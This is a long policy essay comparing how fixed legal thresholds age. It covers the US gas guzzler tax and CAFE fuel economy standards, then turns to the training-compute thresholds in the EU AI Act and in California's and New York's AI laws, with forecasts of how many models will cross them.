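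If the tax persuades one buyer to choose a 27.5 mpg car instead of the guzzler, the company can stop discounting the efficient model and let 1.86 of that model's buyers switch to 27.5 mpg cars too. The second change cancels the 1,351 gallons saved by the first, so average fuel economy does not change.

If a tax credit increases sales of hybrids, a company at its CAFE limit can also sell more guzzlers. With either a subsidy or a tax, the company's total sales could go up or down, depending on what happens to its mid-range models.

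The argument applies only to companies that CAFE constrains. A company that comfortably exceeds the standard, as most Asian makers did in 2010, already sells as many efficient cars as it wants to, so selling fewer guzzlers raises its average. The argument also did not apply to the European firms that paid fines.

CAFE data suggest that the offset was strongest for American companies in the 1990s. Cars that counted as domestic averaged between 26.9 and 28.7 mpg from 1990 to 2000, against a standard of 27.5. By 2009 they averaged 32.1 mpg and the standard was unchanged, so domestic makers as a group could meet it easily.

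Sallee expected higher standards to make the offset more common by constraining Asian companies and persuading European ones to comply. The 2017 averages fit the first part of that forecast, with domestic cars only 0.7 mpg above their standard and imports 0.1 mpg above theirs. The second part fits less well, since some companies were still paying large fines. CAFE targets now also depend on a car's size, which complicates the calculation. The 2016 target was 41.4 mpg for a Honda Fit and 32.8 mpg for a Chrysler 300, so a large guzzler needed less offsetting than a small one with the same mileage.

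In July 2025 Congress cut the penalty for missing CAFE standards to zero. A company can now sell more guzzlers without paying a fine or balancing them with more efficient cars. While the penalty stays at zero, CAFE gives companies little reason to offset a fall in guzzler sales, so the fleet average is more likely to rise when the tax keeps a guzzler off the market.

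## Why the threshold was never updated, and how other legal numbers are

Only Congress can change the gas guzzler tax's threshold or its dollar amounts, and it has changed neither since 1990. Members have proposed a tax that would adjust each year, but the most recent bills never left committee. By contrast, Congress indexed a luxury car tax to inflation within three years of creating it, though it took 24 years to raise and index the minimum size of merger that companies must report. Congress left fuel economy standards to an agency, which raised them several times and then cut them in September 2026.

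### What the agencies can change

Section 4064 of the Internal Revenue Code contains the threshold and all eleven tax amounts, and leaves only technical decisions to agencies. EPA sets the details of the test, and the Treasury can add certain fuels and exempt more kinds of emergency vehicle, but neither can replace 22.5 mpg with another figure. The comparability requirement also prevents EPA from raising the threshold indirectly by making the test harder.

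The Constitution allows Congress to let the Treasury or EPA adjust the tax, within limits written into the law. In *Skinner v. Mid-America Pipeline* (1989), the Supreme Court held that Congress may delegate its taxing power on the same terms as its other powers. In 2025 the court again refused to apply a stricter rule, in a case about the charges telephone companies pay to fund service in rural and poor areas. Carter's 1977 draft would have tied the gas guzzler tax to decisions at the Transportation Department, but the House removed that link.

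### Bills to widen or replace the tax

By 1993 members of Congress and state legislators had introduced several bills to expand the guzzler tax or turn it into a "feebate", which charges buyers of inefficient vehicles and pays buyers of efficient ones. In *Steering with Prices* (1993), John DeCicco of the American Council for an Energy-Efficient Economy and Deborah Gordon of the Union of Concerned Scientists studied what such a policy could achieve. Both groups favoured stricter fuel economy rules.

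They expected fuel use by cars and light trucks to rise from about 6 million barrels a day in 1990 to 8 or 9 million in 2010, and asked how to keep it at the 1990 level. A fuel tax alone would have to raise the price of gasoline by 100 to 200 percent. Feebates averaging 5 to 10 percent of a vehicle's price might achieve the same result. Extending the existing guzzler tax into a feebate would give an average of about 8 percent, so by their estimate the tax was already steep enough, and its main shortcoming was that it covered too few vehicles.

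DeCicco and Gordon also reported early results from a model of a much smaller feebate, worth about $60 per mpg for cars and $110 for light trucks. The model predicted that new vehicles would be 14 percent more efficient by 2010 with the feebate than without it. Manufacturers' design changes accounted for 13 of the 14 percentage points, and buyers' choices for one. But the model left out CAFE, which can cancel the savings, so they treated the effect as uncertain. They also described a proposal, partly DeCicco's own, to link the tax or feebate to a schedule of rising CAFE standards, but Congress did not adopt it.

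State efforts also failed. California's legislature passed a feebate in 1990, but the governor vetoed it. Maryland enacted one in 1992 but never put it into effect, after federal officials argued that national fuel economy law overrode it. In Canada, Ontario had taxed guzzlers since 1989 and added a $100 rebate for efficient cars in 1991, but a 1992 proposal to cover all light trucks failed. In 2009 Senator Jeff Bingaman of New Mexico introduced the Efficient Vehicle Leadership Act, which would have created a national system of fees and rebates, but it also failed.

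The latest version comes from Sean Casten of Illinois and Doris Matsui of California, both Democrats, who introduced it in September 2024 and again in February 2025. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Vehicle Energy Performance Act of 2025* (2025) would replace the whole tax table with a formula:

fee = $5,000 × (median mpg − vehicle's mpg) ÷ (best mpg − median mpg)

The median and the best are those of the previous model year's new vehicles. From model year 2029, cars and light trucks below the median would owe the fee, except for emergency vehicles and commercial vehicles above 8,500 pounds gross weight. Vehicles above the median would earn a rebate of up to $5,000 under a matching formula. The rebates would start two years before the fee.

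Under this bill the threshold would move every year and light trucks would pay. There would be no notches, since a vehicle just below the median would owe only a few dollars. But the fee would be small even for the least efficient cars, because the formula counts electric vehicles. Their official ratings convert electricity into equivalent gasoline, and the best are rated at about 146 mpg. If the median were 26 mpg, each mpg below it would cost about $42. A car rated at 9 mpg would owe about $710, compared with a maximum of $7,700 under the present tax.

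The rebates could also cost far more than the fees brought in. With the same figures, an electric car rated at 110 mpg would qualify for a $3,500 rebate, so rebates on a million of them would cost $3.5 billion. If eight million vehicles paid an average of $200, the fees would bring in $1.6 billion. Carter's draft avoided this problem by matching rebates to receipts.

The bill also has a drafting error. Its inflation clause for the fee applies to the dollar amounts in "subsection (a)(2)", but that paragraph contains none. Read literally, the clause would leave the $5,000 in the fee formula fixed, the same defect the present tax has. The same wording works in the rebate section, where subsection (a)(2) does contain the $5,000.

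The House sent each version to the Ways and Means Committee and the Energy and Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. The bill tracker Congress Docket lists no later action for either bill on its pages *Vehicle Energy Performance Act of 2024* (2024) and *Vehicle Energy Performance Act of 2025* (2025).

Smaller changes have had mixed success. In February 2012 the Senate Finance Committee's *Chairman's Mark of the Highway Investment, Job Creation and Economic Growth Act* (2012) proposed to put the tax's revenue into the fund that pays for highways, but the final highway act that July did not include the proposal. The limousine trade won a tax break in 2005, worth $46 million over ten years, or a few percent of what the tax was then raising. Convenience Store News' *Limousines Look to Escape Gas Guzzler Tax* quotes Lefkowitz, who spoke for the trade, as blaming the tax for a fall in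 the number of small conversion firms from 300 to 20. Lefkowitz had an interest in the outcome, and other things may have hurt those firms.

### Why Congress left it alone

Some of the reasons are documented. The rebates ended because of fears that they would help imports, as DeCicco and Gordon also noted, and the House deliberately separated the tax from CAFE. Opposition to stricter fuel economy rules was strong when Congress last rewrote the tax table. In September 1990, a bill to raise CAFE standards by 40 percent by 2001 won 57 votes in the Senate, three short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster. Six weeks later, the budget act doubled the guzzler tax but left the threshold unchanged.

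The reason the 1990 act doubled the tax but left the threshold unchanged has to be inferred. The act was meant to cut the deficit, and doubling the tax could raise more money from models that were already taxable. Raising the threshold would have made more models taxable and given more companies a reason to object.

Several things may explain the later inaction. Until about 2006, the average car's fuel economy improved so little that the threshold kept most of its effect, so there was no obvious need to raise it. After that, anyone who wanted more efficient cars could press for higher CAFE standards, which covered the whole market and did not require a vote for a tax. Lawmakers may also have forgotten about the tax because it raised little money, though that does not explain why they ignored bills that would have made it much larger.

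A general reluctance to tax drivers probably mattered more. Congress has not raised the federal gasoline tax since 1993 either, even though that tax pays for roads, raises far more money and has many organised supporters.

The guzzler tax also has no expiry date. The tax on heavy tyres, in the neighbouring section of the tax code, has one, and Congress postponed it in 2005, 2011, 2012, 2015 and 2021. Yet the main tyre rate, 9.45 cents for each 10 pounds of load capacity above 3,500 pounds, has not changed since 2004. An expiry date would have made Congress decide whether to keep the guzzler tax, but Congress could easily have renewed the tax with the old numbers.

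### The luxury car tax

The 10 percent luxury tax in the 1990 budget act covered the part of a car's price above $30,000, as well as expensive boats, aircraft, jewellery and furs. Boatbuilders blamed the tax for layoffs, and in August 1993 Congress repealed all of it except the part on cars. In the same legislation, Congress indexed the $30,000 threshold to consumer prices, rounded down to a multiple of $2,000. The threshold rose to $32,000 in 1994 and $40,000 in 2002. That was 33 percent more than in 1991, almost the same as the 32 percent rise in consumer prices.

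Congress set the tax rate separately, and in 1996 it scheduled the rate to fall by about one percentage point a year, to 3 percent in 2002 and zero afterwards. The tax on a $50,000 car was $2,000 in 1991 and $300 in 2002. Indexing alone would have reduced it to $1,000, and the lower rate cut it by another $700. Indexing can keep a legal number up to date, but it doesn't prevent a legislature from abolishing the rule.

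Congress indexed the luxury tax but not the guzzler tax. If the luxury threshold had stayed at $30,000, inflation would have made more ordinary cars taxable, and their buyers and makers would have complained. The guzzler tax's fixed rates and threshold instead lowered the real cost to the companies that paid and left more cars untaxed.

### The merger threshold

The fixed dollar threshold in the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 came to cover too many mergers. The act requires companies to notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department before a large merger, and then usually to wait 30 days while the agencies decide whether to challenge it. The main threshold was $15 million, and the law did not adjust it for inflation.

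Prices tripled between 1976 and 2000, so $15 million in 2000 was worth only about $5 million in 1976 money. Deals that Congress had considered too small to report now needed a filing. The number of reported deals rose from 1,529 in fiscal year 1991 to 4,926 in 2000. Much of that increase came from a merger boom, but inflation and economic growth also kept pushing smaller deals over the reporting threshold.

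In December 2000 Congress raised the threshold to $50 million, close to the original figure adjusted for inflation, and ordered yearly adjustments from 2005. Filings fell to 1,187 in fiscal year 2002, but part of the drop came from the end of the boom, so the figures do not isolate the effect of the new threshold. Filing fees partly funded the agencies, and Congress made up for the lost revenue by replacing the flat $45,000 fee with a scale that rose to $280,000 for the largest deals.

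The yearly adjustment follows gross national product, the total income of the country's residents, instead of consumer prices. National income grows with population and productivity as well as prices, so this index rises faster. The threshold reached $126.4 million in 2025, but would have been about $85 million if it had followed consumer prices. The threshold can also fall, as it did in 2010, when it went from $65.2 million to $63.4 million after the recession.

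As conditions change, a rule with a fixed threshold can cover more cases or fewer. The merger rule applies above its threshold, so it covered more deals as they grew in dollar terms. The guzzler tax covered fewer cars over time because it applies below its threshold and cars became more efficient. Companies that had to file for small mergers could show Congress what it cost them, but few people suffer an obvious, personal loss when a car at 23 mpg goes untaxed. This difference may help explain why Congress corrected the merger threshold, though only after 24 years, and left the guzzler tax alone.

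### CAFE and the power to revise

Congress gave the Transportation Department power to set CAFE standards at the "maximum feasible" level. The department used this power to relax the car standard for model years 1986 to 1989, and then kept the standard at 27.5 mpg for two decades. For six of those years, Congress prevented any change by barring the department from spending money on new standards. In 2007, however, Congress required new cars and light trucks together to average at least 35 mpg by 2020.

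Recent standards have changed with each administration. NHTSA's *Final Rule* page describes a 2021 proposal to raise standards by 8 percent a year instead of the 1.5 percent set under the first Trump administration. The final Biden rule raised the 2026 standard by more than the proposed 8 percent, according to Claims Journal's *US Finalizes New Lower Fuel Economy Standards in Boost For Gas-Powered Vehicles* (2026). NHTSA's *Corporate Average Fuel Economy Standards for Passenger Cars and Light Trucks* (2024) then set smaller increases for the following years.

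| Year of rule | Model years | Yearly increase in the standards |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2021 to 2026 | 1.5% |
| 2022 | 2024 to 2026 | 8% in 2024 and 2025, 10% in 2026 |
| 2024 | 2027 to 2031 | Cars 2%; light trucks 0% until 2029, then 2% |
| 2026 | 2022 to 2031 | Much lower levels; the proposal had 0.25% a year in the later years |

Congress removed the penalties before the department cut the standards. The penalty was originally $5 per car for every 0.1 mpg that a company's fleet fell below its standard, and by the 2010s it was only $5.50. A 2015 law told agencies to adjust nearly all their civil penalties for inflation. NHTSA (2022) applied the first large increase, to $14, from model year 2019, after years of attempts to delay or cancel it and two court decisions against the agency. At that rate, a company that sold a million cars and missed its standard by 1 mpg would owe $140 million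 instead of $55 million.

General Motors paid $128.2 million in these penalties for model years 2016 and 2017, according to Claims Journal's *US Declares Biden Fuel Economy Rules Exceeded Legal Authority* (2025). The budget law of July 2025 then set the penalty at zero. The indexing requirement can't raise it from there, because any percentage increase on zero is zero.

NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, signed the new standards on 25 September 2026, and the Transportation Department released them three days later. The department expects new cars and light trucks to average about 34.9 mpg in model year 2031, down from 50.4 mpg under the Biden rules. That is slightly above the 34.5 mpg NHTSA proposed in December 2025 and slightly below the 35 mpg Congress had required for 2020.

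The government gave both legal and economic reasons. NHTSA's earlier announcement, *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Key Step*, argued that the Biden administration had ignored a ban in the CAFE law on considering electric vehicles when it set the standards. The law does contain such a ban, but its reach is disputed. The department also says the new rule will cut the average price of a new vehicle by $1,300. But the Center for Biological Diversity's *Trump Administration Sued Over Fuel Economy Rollback* (2026) points out that the department's own analysis puts the extra spending on fuel at more than $1,600 over the vehicle's life. On those figures the average buyer would lose about $300, although the buyer saves at once and pays for the extra fuel over many years.

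The Center for Biological Diversity also says the rule would allow the 2031 fleet to be less efficient than the 2024 fleet, whereas Roll Call calls 34.9 mpg a modest increase over a 2024 average of about 30.1 mpg. The two comparisons probably use different scales, one based on laboratory tests and the other on real driving.

Opponents went to court within days. On 2 October, the center, the Sierra Club and three other groups petitioned a federal appeals court (St. John, 2026, *Environmental groups sue Trump administration over eased vehicle fuel economy rules*). A coalition of 26 states, counties and cities announced its own challenge the same day (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026, *Attorney General Ellison files lawsuit challenging Trump Administration's illegal rollback*). A month later, a group representing General Motors, Toyota, Volkswagen and other companies backed the government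 in the litigation (Shepardson, 2026, *Automakers back Trump administration's rollback of US fuel economy rules*).

A win for the plaintiffs might change little, because a court could restore the 50.4 mpg path but only Congress can restore the fines. Law360's *NHTSA Fuel Economy Regs Overhaul Crushes EV Ambitions* cites experts who call the new standards "seemingly inconsequential" because there are no penalties. The level of the standards still matters somewhat, since a later Congress might bring the penalty back, and a later administration would then have to start from whatever standards were in force.

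### What each method costs

| Method | Predictability | Delay | Exposure to politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled rise (guzzler tax, 1980 to 1986) | High: companies know each level years ahead | None until the schedule ends, then no limit | Low during the schedule; any later change needs a new act |
| Automatic indexing (luxury car tax) | Fairly high: the formula is public, but the exact figure comes late | About a year | Low for each adjustment; Congress can still end the tax |
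| Indexing adopted late (merger threshold) | The number is certain, but its real value drifts | 24 years | High until Congress acts, then low |
| Agency rulemaking (CAFE) | Low beyond the next election | One to three years | High at every revision |

A schedule gives carmakers more notice than an index, which helps because new cars take a long time to design. Under the Casten bill, the Treasury would publish each year's median by 1 December, when many cars of the next model year are already on sale. Their makers would have to set prices before they knew the exact fee. Using the median from three or four years earlier would solve this, but the threshold would always be somewhat out of date.

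The choice of index also affects what the rule does. Consumer prices would be a sensible index for the guzzler tax's dollar amounts, but its mileage threshold would have to follow the fuel economy of new vehicles. A threshold based on all new vehicles would fall if buyers moved to heavier trucks, making the tax more lenient as fuel use rose. A threshold based on cars alone would avoid this.

Rulemaking allows an agency to consider new technology, but it is slow and takes a lot of work. The 2026 CAFE rule runs to 892 pages. When President Biden ordered a review in January 2021 of the standards for 2021 to 2026, the earliest model year that NHTSA could still change was 2024 (NHTSA 2022). The CAFE law requires at least 18 months' notice before a model year to tighten a standard but sets no minimum for relaxing one, so the 2026 rule reaches back to model year 2022, to cars that people had been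 driving for years. Any power of this kind can be used to tighten or relax a standard, including the European Commission's power to amend the compute threshold in the EU's AI Act.

Congress can limit that freedom by setting a minimum, as it did with the 35 mpg requirement for 2020, or by letting an agency move a number in only one direction. Carter's link between the guzzler tax and CAFE had no such limit, so the 2022 and 2024 rules would have extended the tax to many more cars. The September 2026 rule would then have exempted many of them again.

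## How fixed compute thresholds in AI law work and age

Several AI laws apply only to models trained with more than a fixed amount of computation. The European Union's threshold is 10^25 operations, or 10 trillion trillion, and California and New York set theirs ten times higher. As these thresholds age, more models exceed them because companies buy more and better chips. Training methods also improve, so developers need less computation for the same capability, and a model can be as capable as the ones lawmakers had in mind but still fall below the threshold.

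### Counting the operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes compute thresholds in operations per second. The laws use the total, so a small cluster of chips can exceed the threshold if it runs for long enough.

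Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, describe two ways to work out the total. The first starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each × training time × share of peak speed achieved

Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second, and training usually achieves 20 to 60 percent of the peak. In July 2024 the company xAI became the first to run 100,000 H100s in one cluster. At 40 percent of peak speed, a training run on that cluster would pass the EU threshold in about three days and the American one in about 29.

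The second method starts from the design of the model:

training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. For each token, training takes about six operations per parameter, two to make a prediction and four to adjust the parameters. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so multiplying the three numbers gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations (FLOP). A more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6 percent. When outsiders have to guess some of the inputs, the results of the two methods can differ by a factor of two.

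### Why lawmakers chose compute

Lawmakers wanted a quantity that companies would know before a dangerous model reached the public. No one can fully test a model's abilities until it exists, but a company has to reserve chips and choose a design before it starts training. According to Erben and colleagues, developers usually have a rough parameter count one to three months before training and a final configuration in the last two weeks. The same argument appears in the AI Act. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that, according to the Act's recitals, training takes "considerable planning", including the allocation of compute.

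Compute also roughly tracks capability. Erben and colleagues reproduce a chart of 231 language models in which larger training runs generally produced models that predicted text better. The relationship is weaker for average scores across many tasks, and compute is a poor guide to how well a model will do on any one task.

Compute thresholds also have practical advantages. Large training runs are expensive, so a threshold leaves out small companies and most universities. Outsiders can also partly check how much compute a developer used, because a cloud provider knows how many chips a customer used and for how long without seeing the customer's code.

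### The thresholds in law

The first prominent compute threshold came from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a figure that *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) calls arbitrary. In January 2025, the Biden administration used the same number in an export rule, the AI Diffusion Framework. President Trump revoked the executive order later that month, and his administration abandoned the export rule in May.

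**The EU AI Act** has rules for general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, and stricter rules for those with "systemic risk". Under *Article 51*, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which puts it in the stricter group. Its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

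The act allows exceptions to the presumption in both directions. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that the model does not pose a systemic risk, though the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

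The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. Article 51 requires the Commission to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. It sets no deadline, formula or direction, so the Commission decides when a change is necessary.

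**California's SB 53** covers developers of "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. They all must publish a transparency report when they release a model. Developers with annual revenues above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The act defines these as risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The act doesn't set a safety standard that the framework must meet.

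Only the California legislature can change the 10^26 figure. From 1 January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, according to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*, but it can only recommend changes. A version of an earlier bill, California State Assembly's *SB 1047*, set the initial threshold at 10^26 operations and a training cost of $100 million, and would have let a new state agency choose the compute figure from 2027. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in September 2024.

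Governor Kathy Hochul signed **New York's RAISE Act** in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments in 2026 brought it close to California's law, and it has the same 10^26 threshold. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amended law uses California's $500 million revenue test, instead of a test based on compute, to decide which developers face the heaviest duties. The amendments also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

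| Law | Threshold | What crossing it triggers | Who can change the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and security, unless the provider rebuts the presumption | The Commission, when it finds a change necessary |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | A transparency report; a published risk framework if revenue exceeds $500 million | The legislature, with yearly advice from 2027 |
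| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | A transparency report; a published safety framework if revenue exceeds $500 million | The legislature |

### Attempts to raise the EU threshold

The European threshold has attracted the most pressure because it is the lowest and carries the heaviest duties. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted it raised to lighten the burden on local companies. The French company Mistral had an obvious interest in a higher threshold. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates that training Mistral Large 2 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the present threshold and well below 10^26.

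Some experts, as well as companies, wanted the number revised. Bertuzzi listed among them the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI. Erben and colleagues recommended 10^26, because the present figure includes older models that probably don't pose systemic risks.

In February 2026 an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission still hadn't committed to a new number in April. The EU amended the AI Act in May to deal with other problems, including delays to the rules for high-risk systems. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still has 10^25, so the Commission began enforcing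 the rules with a threshold that negotiators had agreed on in December 2023.

### More models above a fixed line

Compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. Companies used more chips, better chips and longer training runs, and in recent years the number of chips has contributed most to the growth. A fixed threshold set near the compute of the largest training runs is therefore soon well below them.

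Only four models in Epoch AI's database exceeded 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2023. A year later there were 24, and Epoch's list from about mid-2025 has 33. These counts are uncertain because many companies no longer publish training details. Epoch rates nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision and ten as speculative, and it names another 22 models that might also exceed 10^25 FLOP. For some models, it has to estimate compute from test scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch tried it on models with known compute.

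Few models had passed the American threshold by then. In Epoch's data, xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first to pass it, with about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP of training compute.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would exceed each threshold by the end of each year. They projected the world's total AI compute, with median growth of about 4.1 times a year, and assumed that 30 to 40 percent would go to training models for release. They then divided this amount among large and small models in the same pattern as in 2017 to 2023. The ranges in the table are 90 percent intervals:

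| End of year | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32 to 64) | 7 (3 to 11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76 to 201) | 47 (27 to 81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |

Each year adds more models than the one before. Kumar and Manning checked their method against 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within its interval. This is weak support for the method, because they had fitted it to data from the same years.

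A separate forecast for 10^26 is close to theirs. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above that line by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. The 2030 figure falls to 61 if investment levels off and rises to 528 if investment booms and spreads to more companies. Erben and colleagues' projection for the EU threshold is also uncertain, with intervals for August 2025 to August 2026 running from 25 to 2,007 models.

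None of these forecasts gives the number of models that a law will cover. Some large Chinese models are never offered in Europe, and video generators may not count as general-purpose. But Epoch counts DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model because R1 is V3 with further training, while a regulator might have to deal with both.

A regulator with a fixed staff can't examine 165 models as closely as 20. One remedy is to define the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning expect that a law covering every new model within a factor of ten of that run would capture 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, with no upward trend. Erben and colleagues object that companies couldn't be sure where the threshold would be when they planned a model, and that a leading developer might time its announcements to move it. They think the most serious problem is that a threshold tied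 to the largest runs may miss models that reach similar capabilities with less compute.

### Less compute for the same capability

Algorithmic efficiency is a measure of how little compute it takes to reach a given capability. It rises as researchers find better model designs, cleaner data and better training methods. If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, then:

compute needed after t years = compute needed now ÷ r^t

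The best-known estimate for language models comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues. They found that from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. That is close to a threefold fall each year. For image recognition, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found in 2020 that the compute needed halved more slowly, every 16 months.

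Suppose a capability takes 10^26 FLOP today and the compute required falls threefold each year. The requirement would drop below the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP after about 25 months, and after three years it would be 10^26 ÷ 27, or about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. A developer could then build a model with that capability and stay below both the EU and American thresholds.

More recent studies dispute the threefold rate, some finding it too high and others too low. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues looked for the sources of the 22,000-fold gain that Ho's estimates imply for 2012 to 2023. They tested individual improvements on small models and searched the literature for others, but these explained less than a hundredfold gain. They attribute most of the rest to the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage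 grows with the size of the training run. If they are right, efficiency has improved much more slowly for small models than people had assumed, and small models would take longer to catch up.

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reached almost the opposite conclusion in December 2025. He estimated that the training compute needed to match earlier models fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025, based on the models that matched them with the least compute. His figure includes later stages of training, which have driven much of the recent progress and which Ho's figure largely leaves out.

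| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute needed after three years, from 10^26 | Time to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 3.7 × 10^24 | 25 months |
| 16-fold (Scher, low end) | 2.4 × 10^22 | 10 months |
| 60-fold (Scher, high end) | 4.6 × 10^20 | 7 months |

Scher's rates are more current, but they are hard to believe over three years. OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020, so after three years even the 16-fold rate would mean matching a 10^26 model with less than a tenth of GPT-3's compute. His estimate also depends on a few unusually efficient models, some of which may have learned from the outputs of larger ones. A rate somewhat above threefold seems the safest assumption for now. Better evidence would be expensive because it requires repeating huge training runs with one improvement removed at a time. Erben and colleagues suggest that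 regulators might pay for such experiments.

Greater efficiency doesn't usually take the leading companies below the threshold, because they use the gains to train larger models. It mainly benefits developers a year or two behind them. Whether this matters depends on the danger a law is meant to address. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon doesn't become safer when better models appear. Other risks may shrink as people get used to a capability and build defences against it, which is a reason to let the law stop covering older capabilities.

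The two drifts therefore call for changes in opposite directions. EU negotiators settled on a threshold of 10^25 in December 2023. If it had risen with the largest training runs, at four to five times a year, it would now be between 6 × 10^26 and 1.3 × 10^27. If it had fallen at Ho's rate, along with the compute needed to reach a fixed capability, it would now be 3.7 × 10^23. The Commission has to decide what the threshold is for before it can say whether 10^25 is too low or too high.

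Erben and colleagues would use the compute threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They recommend reviewing it twice a year. At recent growth rates, training compute would double between reviews, and each review would have to allow for that. They would lower the threshold only as a last resort, because a lower one would cover many old models along with the efficient new ones.

### What a training total can miss

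A model's abilities also depend on how much compute it uses when it runs. "Reasoning" models, starting with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, work through a problem at length before they answer, and they often do better with more time. This run-time compute doesn't change the training total. Epoch AI doesn't try to estimate o1's training compute from its test scores, because the extra compute at run time disrupts the usual relationship between training compute and scores.

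Compute for running models is also growing fastest. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for November 2026, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6 times.

Distillation, training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, is harder to classify. Under the European Commission's *Recital 111*, the total should include "synthetic data generation", which can decide whether the rules apply. Suppose a company trains a model with 150 billion parameters on 6 trillion tokens, which takes 5.4 × 10^24 FLOP. If it generated those tokens with its own 500-billion-parameter model, at two operations per parameter for each token, that took another 6 × 10^24. The total is 1.14 × 10^25, just over the EU threshold, although the training run alone is well under it. This total excludes the compute used to train the larger model.

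The sum is also hard to check if the larger model belongs to another firm, because a company that buys outputs through that firm's online service doesn't see the chips that produced them.

The first version of New York's RAISE Act covered models distilled from a frontier model if their compute cost more than $5 million, as A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains. The amended definition uses only the threshold of 10^26 operations, so a distilled model needs that much compute of its own to qualify.

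A similar problem arises when developers modify a finished model, often with fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). California counts the compute used for both, and for any other "material modifications", according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). New York also counts further training of an existing model. Companies that only use other firms' models or build applications on them are exempt, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

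Counting the extra compute doesn't help much when a small amount of it greatly improves a model. DeepSeek spent about 20 percent of R1's compute on the later training that gave the model its reasoning ability. Erben and colleagues warn that if companies kept reusing old base models and improving them with little compute, capabilities could rise a lot while total compute hardly changed. Compute thresholds would then be useless for spotting new dangers in advance. They saw no sign of this in 2025, when companies were still building larger clusters.

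Some companies may also update their models continuously instead of training them in separate runs. A model's total training compute would then rise gradually, with no obvious date on which the developer knew it would pass the threshold. The EU's two-week notice period depends on such a date.

### The argument over compute as a filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the main case for compute thresholds in 2024. As Kumar and Manning summarise it, compute is an effective first filter for finding general-purpose models that might be risky and deserve a closer look. The quantity used in a first filter only has to be easy to measure and roughly related to capability, even if it doesn't measure danger directly. The filter can flag some harmless models if a later test clears them.

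Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere, criticized compute thresholds the same year in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She called them "shortsighted" as governments had implemented them, and argued that the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing quickly. Smaller models had repeatedly outperformed much larger ones. Nobody could reliably predict which abilities would appear at which scale, so there was little reason to think that danger began at 10^25 or 10^26 operations. If governments used compute at all, she wanted them to adjust the thresholds as the field changed and combine them with other measures of risk.

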